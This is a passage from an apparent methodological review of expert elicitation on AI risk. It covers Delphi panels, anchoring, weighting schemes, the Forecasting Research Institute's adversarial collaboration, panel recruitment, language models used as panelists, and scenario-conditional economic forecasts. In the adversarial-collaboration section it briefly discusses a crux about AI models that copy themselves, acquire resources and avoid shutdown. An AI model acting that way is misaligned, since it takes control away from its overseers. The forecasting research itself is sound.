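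Two later reviews reached different conclusions. In 1991, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He also found no evidence that panels agreed because their members had shared information, and he attributed most of the agreement to pressure to conform, transmitted through the statistical feedback. In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted the results of experiments and found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate individual answers in 12 studies and lost in two. Delphi groups also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. A few other comparisons were ties.

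Rowe and Wright also argued that many of these experiments were poor tests. Typically, students had answered almanac questions and received only medians or averages as feedback, so they had little expertise to share and no way to share it. In their own experiment, published in 1996, they compared feedback of numbers with feedback of reasons. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but when they did, the new forecasts tended to be better. A panel that exchanges reasons may therefore look less successful than one that exchanges numbers, because it converges less, even though its changes tend to be better.

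Feedback could plausibly improve a median if the people who know least move most and the people who know most hold out, because the middle of the group then drifts towards the better-informed answers. This works only if the better-informed people are also more confident. In the invented panel on disability claims, all nine experts moved by the same proportion, and the median did not change. In an experiment published in 2011, Fergus Bolger and colleagues found that the majority's opinion was the strongest influence on whether people changed their forecasts, which suggests that a well-informed minority may struggle to shift the group.

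Written reasons can also show that a disagreement comes only from a question's wording. Lorenz and Fritz ran Delphi procedures with language models as the panelists and compared the results with those of human panels. On one question about ransomware, the two kinds of panel gave systematically different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz could tell only from the rationales that the question was ambiguous about what the panelists should assume. Once they clarified it, the estimates became consistent.

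### Baselines and examples

The group's median is one anchor, and panelists may encounter other anchors before the first round. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's best-known experiment on anchoring (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

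Panelists have good reason to use a baseline given in a question about AI, unlike a random number from a spun wheel, so the baseline's influence is harder to judge. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel showed its members a figure of 2 percent for AI-assisted work hours, a low forecast might have reflected knowledge of slow adoption or just the low starting point.

Examples in a question can similarly affect the answers. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, members of the public who typed a percentage gave a median of 5 percent for the risk of human extinction. Those who used a scale of odds with examples of rare events gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. Neither figure is obviously the public's real opinion, and a researcher who had used only one format would not have known how much the answer depended on it.

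Organisers can at least measure the effect of a shared anchor by randomly giving half the panel a different baseline or set of examples. If the two halves give similar answers, the change probably matters little. More rounds won't correct a shared anchor, because the answers will converge on a point the anchor has already shifted.

### Keeping the disagreement

Murray Turoff, a computer scientist who co-edited the 1975 handbook, proposed a version called the policy Delphi, which tries to bring out the strongest opposing views. He thought a policy question has no experts, only informed advocates and referees. Panelists rate each option for its desirability and feasibility, and each argument for its importance and validity. The facilitator uses later rounds to find out why the ratings differ. Two panelists may both oppose letting machines decide benefit claims, one because machines make errors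 and the other because officials would lose the skill to take over again. A policy Delphi would record both reasons, so a minister could respond to each. It would not produce a probability, so it complements forecasting.

Two newer protocols still use probabilities but handle discussion differently. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make private estimates, see everyone's anonymous answers, and discuss them with a facilitator, who looks for ambiguous wording and evidence that some experts haven't seen. They then make a second private estimate, without having to agree, and the organisers combine the estimates mathematically.

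In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts make private judgments, discuss them openly, and then agree on one probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing them all. An expert can accept this distribution as a fair summary while privately disagreeing with it. Because the experts talk face to face, or at least openly, a forceful colleague can dominate, so a great deal depends on the facilitator.

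Organisers can also give some experts more weight than others. *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg, 1964) reports an early RAND experiment that based the consensus on the experts' ratings of their own competence. The mathematician Roger Cooke preferred to test the experts. In his classical model, they give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't.

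With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above. Suppose expert K's counts are 1, 8, 10 and 1, and expert L's are 4, 6, 6 and 4. Cooke measures the mismatch as 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of questions, *s* the observed share in each group and *p* the expected share. He then calculates the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large. This is 0.97 for K and 0.006 for L, whose ranges missed eight true values when about two misses were expected. A second score is higher for narrower ranges, and an expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Because calibration scores differ so much, L could hardly make up the difference by giving narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls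 below a cut-off get no weight.

This works well for a nuclear engineer, who can be tested on records of component failures they haven't seen. For long-run social change, test questions are hard to find, and nobody has a set of resolved questions about how societies change when machines take over their decisions. Organisers could ask about last year's labour share in an unfamiliar country or about AI use in an agency whose audit is due next month. Good answers would show that an expert knows the present and is honest about uncertainty, but not that the expert can foresee 2040. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts of slow-moving variables in world politics over periods of up to 25 years. On some types of question, experts beat a simple extrapolation even at 25 years, but their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less.

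### Eighty hours of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months to share their best arguments and an incentive to do so. Neither side materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Some critics suspected that the participants had hardly engaged with each other, or that nobody had presented the case for worry well.

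The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended or approved the worried experts. The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

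Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant worked 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their forecasts. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions.

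| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' arguments explain little of the worried group's five-point drop. Six of the group lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. A Delphi facilitator who saw only the medians could easily have concluded that the sceptics had persuaded the worried group.

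Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group for the best arguments on both sides, each group's summary of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. That is better evidence of engagement than most Delphi studies can offer, although people may be able to summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

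Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and the median worried participant 25 percent. A sceptic with the alias Flint put the chance of catastrophe at 1.1 percent and would raise it to only 1.3 percent after such a finding. A worried participant with the alias Riley would go from 30 percent to 35 with the finding and to about 24 without it. The gap between them would therefore narrow only if there were no such finding, and then mostly because Riley's estimate had fallen. For the median pair, resolving this crux would be expected to shrink the gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to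 about 21.5.

The groups were closer on slower and broader harms. The median sceptic put 90 percent on AI outperforming people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant put 88 percent on it. They put 30 and 40 percent, respectively, on a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. But people can agree that a gradual loss of control is likely and still disagree about when it will happen. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045.

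The remaining disagreement was largely about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record favours the other side. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but that an argument that fails to move people with good forecasting records is still probably not good enough. Both points seem fair, but neither settles which group is right about AI. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it also can't show how common either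 view is among experts.

Small or unclear shifts in belief are normal in this kind of work. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

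Rosenberg and colleagues also found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think people would treat such a change mostly as a sign of surprising new information, and less as a reason to conform, but they could not separate the two. It is similarly unclear whether a Delphi panelist who sees the group's median and moves towards it is responding to information or conforming.

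## Who counts as an expert on a change that spans economics, politics and AI?

A panel can exchange reasons carefully and still give misleading answers if its organisers didn't invite people with the relevant knowledge. For diffuse AI risks, that knowledge is spread across several professions. One example is the earlier question of what percentage of disability-benefit claims an agency will decide in 2031 without an official reading the file. A computer scientist may know whether software could handle the claims, and someone who buys software for governments knows how long a ministry takes to install it. A labour economist can estimate what will happen to the officials' jobs, and a lawyer or political scientist may know whether courts and voters would accept the change. Organisers usually ask every panellist the whole question, including the parts outside their field.

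### One panel, two medians

Suppose that five computer scientists and two specialists in public administration give central forecasts, in percent. The numbers are invented.

| Field | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 15, 30, 35, 40, 60 |
| Public administration | 8, 20 |

If every person counts equally, the median is 30. But an organiser could reasonably say that the two fields should count equally, since computer science doesn't deserve more influence just because more computer scientists replied. Each computer scientist then gets a weight of 10 percent and each administration specialist gets 25 percent. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half. The total is 25 percent at 8, 35 percent at 15 and 60 percent at 20, so the same forecasts now have a median of 20.

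Giving each field equal weight makes the result depend heavily on very few people. If the second administration specialist had said 32 instead of 20, the equal-field median would have risen from 20 to 32, while the median with one vote per person would have risen only from 30 to 32.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked experts how fast the US economy would grow around 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. The median economist said 3.5 percent a year and the median AI expert said 5.3 percent. The figure for all experts together was about 4 percent, closer to the economists' answer partly because economists made up 57 percent of the experts.

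The mix of professions may matter less than this suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the professions on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel two at a time, question by question. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The Institute concluded that the groups predict similar futures. But each group had only about 70 to 120 members, and they disagreed widely among themselves, so moderate differences between groups would be hard to detect. The comparison also covers only the professions the Institute invited.

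### Who was invited and who answered

Karger and colleagues compiled lists of experts to contact, to avoid relying on volunteers. The lists covered economists who had published on AI or economic growth, people who had spoken at events about AI and the economy, staff of the 100 top-ranked economics institutions, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at US think tanks. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147, or 3 percent, completed the survey. After rechecking credentials, they kept 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals.

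The researchers hoped to recruit 50 of the most famous economists. They invited every winner of the Nobel prize in economics, every past and present member of a well-known panel of leading US economists, and 200 highly ranked authors, but only two people took part. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which probably appealed more to junior researchers than to Nobel laureates.

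The economists who took part differed from the whole group invited in several ways:

| Economists (percent) | Invited | Took part |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years of experience | 57 | 26 |
| In North America | 55 | 35 |
| In Europe | 41 | 60 |
| At least one paper in a top-five journal | 56 | 37 |
| 10,000 or more citations | 26 | 10 |

A low response rate biases a sample only if the people who reply would have answered differently from those who don't, and a rate of 3 percent leaves a lot of room for that. The rate also varied greatly between groups. Of the 54 superforecasters contacted, 38 (70 percent) completed the survey. The survey's comparison of economists and superforecasters is therefore between a small fraction of a large community and most of a small one.

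The MIT-led Delphi, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), defined experts more broadly, as people with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions related to the harms of AI. Panelists needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Nearly all of the 272 panelists met the work requirement, and 85 percent met the research requirement.

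Saeri and colleagues recruited panelists by emailing people in a database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, publishing a sign-up form, and approaching professional networks. They could track the response rate only for the emails and nominations, because nobody knows how many people saw the other invitations. Of the 826 people invited by email or nomination, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. If that count uses the same basis as the panel's total, the other 109 panelists came through the form and the networks.

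The 20 percent response rate is much higher than the economic survey's 3 percent, but the two are hard to compare because people recommended by colleagues for a study of their own subject are more likely to agree than economists unexpectedly asked for a day's work. Referral also tends to bring in people who know each other and may hold similar views.

Murphy and colleagues sought prominent experts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its first three surveys drew on 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, who made up 35 percent of the experts. Most of the computer scientists and economists are professors, and 20 of the industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. If the Institute has to rebuild the panel for its 2030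 vote, its planned mix would halve the economists' share, so the judges could differ noticeably as a group from the forecasters.

Even two panels of economists can give different forecasts. When the Institute put part of the economic-effects survey to its own panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent among the economists Karger and colleagues had recruited. The two groups differ in seniority, but most answers to the original survey probably also came earlier, and AI had advanced in the meantime, so it is unclear how much of the gap each cause explains.

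### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting gives more influence to groups that make up a smaller share of respondents than of invitees. Karger and colleagues reweighted their economists by years of experience and by continent. If they had corrected only for having more than 20 years of experience, each economist above that threshold would have had a weight of 57/26, or about 2.2, and everyone else 43/74, or about 0.6, so the senior economists would each have counted nearly four times as much as the others.

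The correction makes the result less precise because the result then depends more on fewer people. A common approximation of the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is each person's weight. In this simplified case it gives 46, so the 69 weighted answers are about as informative as 46 unweighted ones.

Reweighting works if senior economists who reply think like those who don't. Suppose that, of 100 senior economists, 20 expect AI to transform the economy and 80 don't. If people who find AI exciting are more willing to spend a day on the study, five of the 20 might reply but only two of the 80. Then 71 percent of those who reply would expect AI to transform the economy, compared with 20 percent of the whole group. Multiplying all seven replies by 2.2 would not change the 71 percent.

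Karger and colleagues say that reweighting had minimal effects on their results, which is fair for the growth forecasts. But they also report moderate to large changes in the long-range forecasts of how many Americans will be in the labour force, although these stayed within the panel's range of uncertainty. They did not reweight the other groups, which were too small, and they say that those results describe the people recruited and not the wider professions. Even for economists, the weights match the sample to the list of people invited, so they cannot correct the results if that list left out a relevant kind of expert.

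### Missing fields and missing places

None of the three studies specifically recruited political scientists, sociologists or historians. Karger et al. and the Forecasting Research Institute both chose people from economics, the AI industry and AI policy, and the Institute added computer scientists. Some of the policy specialists surely trained in political science, but the organisers selected them for their work on AI policy and didn't count their disciplines.

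Saeri and colleagues published their panel's regions, employers, gender and areas of AI risk, but not its academic fields. Many panelists co-authored the paper, and their affiliations include a philosophy department, an economics faculty, business schools and an institute for law and technology. None of these co-authors lists a department of political science, sociology or history, but this is weak evidence about the panel's fields because many list only a university.

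The gap matters more for diffuse risks than for most other questions about AI. A historian of the civil service could say how earlier officials lost or kept their discretion when offices adopted new machines. A political scientist who studies states that depend on oil revenue could judge whether AI profits would make governments less accountable, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Such people can evidently be recruited, since GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel* lists 80 researchers from fields that include political science, sociology, psychology, economics and communication. But they were writing a checklist for researchers who use language models, which is a much easier task for a sociologist than making a forecast for 2050. Some historians might well refuse to give a percentage, and an organiser who accepts only percentages would lose them.

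The panel was also geographically narrow. Karger and colleagues required their economists to work for an organisation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and only about 5 percent of the economists who took part were outside Europe and North America. The industry and policy professionals worked for US organisations or for companies with a significant US presence. This is defensible for forecasts of the US economy, and the weights reduce the excess of Europeans.

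An uneven regional mix is hard to defend in a study of risks to the whole world. The MIT-led panel included people from 37 countries, but 79 percent of the 211 members with a recorded region were from North America or Europe. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Countries where most people work informally and the state struggles to keep records could gain or lose from AI in ways that few of these panelists have seen at first hand.

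### Specialists, forecasters and the people affected

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought general forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 kinds of AI risk apart. They accept that this may make their panel's probabilities less well calibrated. Superforecasters, by contrast, are generalists chosen for their accuracy. They must have finished in the top 2 percent in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or have been highly accurate on a public site that asks similar questions. Those questions were mostly about world politics and had answers within a few years at most. Skill at them probably reflects good habits, such as starting from how often something has happened before, but such habits help less when nothing similar has happened.

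People affected by a change have a different claim to be heard. A person who has appealed against a benefits decision may know that officials sign files without reading them, which would make the starting figure in the question wrong. Claimants and clerks can also judge better than engineers how bad a wrong refusal is. The public samples in the two Forecasting Research Institute projects don't fill this role, because their members were not chosen for their experience of AI decisions and answered the same questions about national trends as the experts. The MIT-led panel judged that members of the public affected by AI are among the most vulnerable, but it reserved no seats for them.

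An organiser can ask different experts about different parts of the question. Engineers could give the probability that a reliable claims system exists by 2029, say 60 percent. Administration specialists could then forecast the share of claims that officials won't read, perhaps 20 percent on average if the system exists and 2 percent if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8 percent, and nobody has answered outside their field. This works only if both groups mean the same thing by "reliable". It also ignores the possibility that politics affects whether the system exists, for example if a scandal stops the funding. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts in two such steps, but each respondent answered both.

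### Concern, money and narrow specialties

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried about AI than their peers. The study's definition of expertise could add to this effect. A labour economist who looked at AI, decided it was an ordinary technology and went back to studying pensions would probably not have the two years in an AI risk role needed to join. A defence of the definition is that people study what worries them, so concern and knowledge often go together, and a panel of people who had never thought about AI risk would be worse. Organisers could estimate the size of the effect by asking everyone who declines one question, such as how worried they are about AI, and comparing the answers with the panel's.

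Commercial interests could bias experts' answers in either direction. Employees of an AI company may gain if people believe that the technology will be powerful, and lose if people believe that it will be harmful. They also see systems before release and know what they cost to run, which is a good reason to ask them. In the MIT-led panel, only nine of the 227 members with a recorded employer worked for a frontier AI company. Saeri and colleagues point out that anonymous answers, reported only in aggregate, limit the influence of any one person's interests, but this doesn't remove a bias that many panelists share. Funders have interests too, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say that it did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

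The panelists in that study rated the severity of a risk only if they had claimed expertise in it. This keeps out guesses, but it also means that the people judging each danger have made it their subject, and Saeri and colleagues note that they may be especially concerned about it. The specialties were rather broad, since the published counts imply that the average panelist claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. The panel was strongest on technical opacity and thinner on several of the slow economic harms. There were 163 people who claimed expertise in AI systems that nobody can interpret, compared with 80 for the centralisation of power, 66 for inequality and unemployment, and 34 for environmental harm.

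In one question, all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although the people who claimed expertise in it had rated its severity only twentieth, so the specialists don't seem to have exaggerated that risk, at least. But the two questions measure different things. A better test would have a few randomly chosen outsiders rate each risk on the same scale as the specialists.

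### Language models as panelists

If experts are scarce, slow and expensive, an organiser might replace them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz tried this for every role in a Delphi. Five model panelists get the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and each writes an estimate with reasons. Another model acts as the facilitator.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panelists on questions with known answers. They used three published benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result, showed the panel the others, and asked for the missing figure in a single round of estimates. For the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both since superseded), the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The typical error was about 4.5 to 6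 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.30 or less, so the models were relying on knowledge about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers. The models were still overconfident, since the ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39 to 80 percent of the time.

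The comparison with human panels was more mixed. Murray and colleagues (2025) had asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with help from AI of varying ability. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. On ransomware questions, the models came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers. Bamber and colleagues (2019) had asked specialists to estimate how much the ice sheets would contribute to sea level. The models' estimate for 2050 under high warming was about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

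The personas added little. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 after the facilitator's feedback, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. In effect, five personas on one model are close to a single panelist, and telling a model to be a sociologist would probably not replace a missing sociologist. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the narrow final range.

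These results may not carry over to questions with no answer key. In the benchmark test, the panel saw many results very similar to the missing one, but a panel asked about a country where AI makes most government decisions would have no similar cases to draw on. The models also diverged most from people, and from each other, on distant dates and open-ended quantities, which are common in questions about diffuse risks. Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learned from text that includes those experts' publications and could easily share their mistakes. For the sea-level study, Lorenz and Fritz could not rule out that the models had seen the original results. They claim only that the method can estimate well-specified quantities from supplied evidence. An organiser could still use the method cheaply to check a draft question about institutions for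 ambiguous wording before putting it to people.

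## What do experts forecast for the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress?

A forecast of economic growth in 2030 depends on both how far the forecaster expects AI to advance and how they expect it to affect the economy. Suppose two hypothetical economists both forecast growth of 2.5 percent a year. The first gives rapid AI progress a 10 percent chance, and expects growth of 7 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The second gives it a 50 percent chance, but expects growth of only 3 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. If rapid progress arrived, only the first would advise a finance minister to prepare for a boom.

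Conditional elicitation separates the two judgments by describing a few possible states of the world, asking respondents how likely each one is, and then asking for a forecast that assumes each in turn, as the climate researchers did with their corridors of warming. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues used this method for AI and the US economy. They surveyed the 69 economists and 52 AI experts (people from AI companies and policy institutes) discussed in the previous section, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

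### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, and closely resemble those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student. In the moderate scenario, it is a collaborator, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, compresses years of research into months or days, and can write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality and negotiate the book's contract.

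Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe AI's abilities, not its adoption, and that laws, social norms or technical difficulties could delay the use of a capable system. Respondents' economic forecasts therefore depend partly on how long they expect that delay to last.

Respondents estimated the probability that a later panel would pick each scenario as the best match for 2030. The average economist gave 38.6 percent to slow, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid. The AI experts' averages were similar, at 38.1, 45.9 and 16.1 percent. But the economists differed a lot, with a quarter of them giving the slow scenario less than 17 percent and another quarter giving it 60 percent or more.

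Everyone then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both under each scenario and with no scenario assumed (the unconditional forecast). For five of these outcomes, including growth, they also gave 10th and 90th percentile forecasts, but only for the unconditional and rapid cases.

### The economists' answers

The table shows the economists' median central forecasts. Growth is an average over the five years before the date. Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Life satisfaction is the national average of people's ratings of their own lives, from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best).

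| Outcome | Recent value | Forecast for | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.4 | 2030 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| | | 2050 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Labour-force participation, percent | 62.6 | 2030 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| | | 2050 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10 percent of households, percent | 71.2 | 2030 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
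| | | 2050 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| Labour share of output, percent | 55.5 | 2030 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| | | 2050 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 2030 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| | | 2050 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The economists think moderate or rapid AI progress is more likely than not, yet their unconditional growth forecast is almost the same as recent growth. They most often attributed this to slow and uneven adoption, and several pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Their forecast is still optimistic by official standards, since eight of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 lay between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

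Even the forecasts for the rapid scenario have historical parallels. US growth averaged about 4 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of the country's wealth in 1939. But small differences in growth compound, and Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger under the rapid forecast than under the unconditional one. No group's median forecast came near the roughly 30 percent annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

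The AI experts' forecasts were close to the economists' for wealth and participation, but not for growth or wages. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3 percent a year around 2050, and a quarter of them said 10 percent or more. They also expected the labour share to fall to 40 percent and unemployment to reach 8 percent, while the economists expected 45 percent and 6 percent. They expected the median household's real income to be $95,000, compared with the economists' $100,000. The AI experts therefore expect a richer country than the economists do, but one in which the typical household gains less. This resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

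The forecasts for the labour share may have started from too high a baseline. The survey used 55.5 percent, but the first official US figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 53.8 percent, already lower than the economists' unconditional forecast for 2030. The comparison is rough, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised its figure upwards and the survey's baseline may come from a slightly different series. But if the baseline was too high, a forecast that subtracts a point or so from it for AI will be wrong whatever effect AI has.

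Forecasts of life satisfaction differ little between the scenarios. In the rapid scenario for 2050, the labour share is seven points lower than in the slow scenario and the wealth share of the richest is about seven points higher, but life satisfaction is only 0.2 lower. Superforecasters gave 7.0 for 2050 in every scenario. One possible explanation is that gains and losses cancel out, since the economists expect the median household's real income to be about $8,000 higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Respondents may also have stayed near the baseline because they reasoned that a national average of this kind rarely changes much. Nobody gave 10th or 90th percentiles for life satisfaction, so we can't tell whether the economists ruled out a large fall or only thought it unlikely.

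In the rapid scenario for 2050, the economists' median forecast for labour force participation was 55 percent, with a median 10th percentile forecast of 45.5 percent and a median 90th of 61.0. Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' whole distributions, which keeps the disagreement that separate medians remove. The pooled distribution puts the chance of participation below 45 percent at roughly one in seven. Participation that low would mean tens of millions of people outside the labour force, a possibility the median forecast doesn't show.

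### Do the answers fit together?

A person's conditional and unconditional forecasts should fit together. If the forecasts are averages, the unconditional one must equal the scenario forecasts weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' forecasts for growth in 2030 nearly satisfy this coherence rule:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

This matches the unconditional median. For participation in 2050, the same sum is

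0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.14 × 55.0 ≈ 57.6

The unconditional median was 58.3. The AI experts' answers were less consistent with each other. Their scenario medians imply 3.7 percent growth around 2050, but their unconditional median was 3.0 percent.

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the rule doesn't hold for the 50th percentiles that respondents gave. Suppose a forecaster is sure that participation will be 60 percent without rapid progress and 40 percent with it, and gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. The weighted average is 56 percent, but the 50th percentile is 60 percent, because that outcome has an 80 percent chance.

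Taking medians across people can break the rule too, even if everyone reports averages and is perfectly consistent. In this invented example, three economists forecast participation:

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Forecast without it | Forecast with it | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| B | 10% | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| C | 10% | 60 | 40 | 58 |

The average chance of rapid progress is 23 percent, and the median forecasts are 60 without it and 40 with it. Weighting those forecasts by that chance gives 55.3, but the median unconditional forecast is 58. The two figures differ because the person who thinks rapid progress is likely also thinks it would be nearly harmless. A mismatch like this is therefore a reason to look at individual answers.

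Karger and colleagues checked individual answers for scenario probabilities that did not sum to 100 percent and for conditional forecasts that contradicted the unconditional one. They invited the people concerned to revise their answers. They removed some unrevised forecasts and kept others, depending on the kind of error. They report that the whole process changed the group results only slightly.

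### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that forecasters mostly agree about how an economy would respond to a given technology, but differ over how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues accept that this partly reconciles some well-known opponents, who agree on the theory but apply it to very different AI systems. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, whereas Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth keeps accelerating.

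To test Cunningham's claim, Karger and colleagues measured how much of the variation in their respondents' forecasts comes from each source. They illustrate the method with these forecasts of growth in 2030, in percent a year, from two invented forecasters. The standard deviation measures how unsure each forecaster is.

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Average growth | Standard deviation |
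|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The average chance of rapid progress is 25 percent. A's rapid forecast gets four times the weight of B's because A thinks the scenario is four times as likely as B does, so the combined rapid forecast is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6. The combined forecast for the other scenario is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24.

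The variance between scenarios depends on how far apart these two forecasts are. It is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)², or about 5.39. Most of it (4.74) comes from each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The other 0.65 comes from their disagreement over the probability of rapid progress, which one puts at 40 percent and the other at 10 percent.

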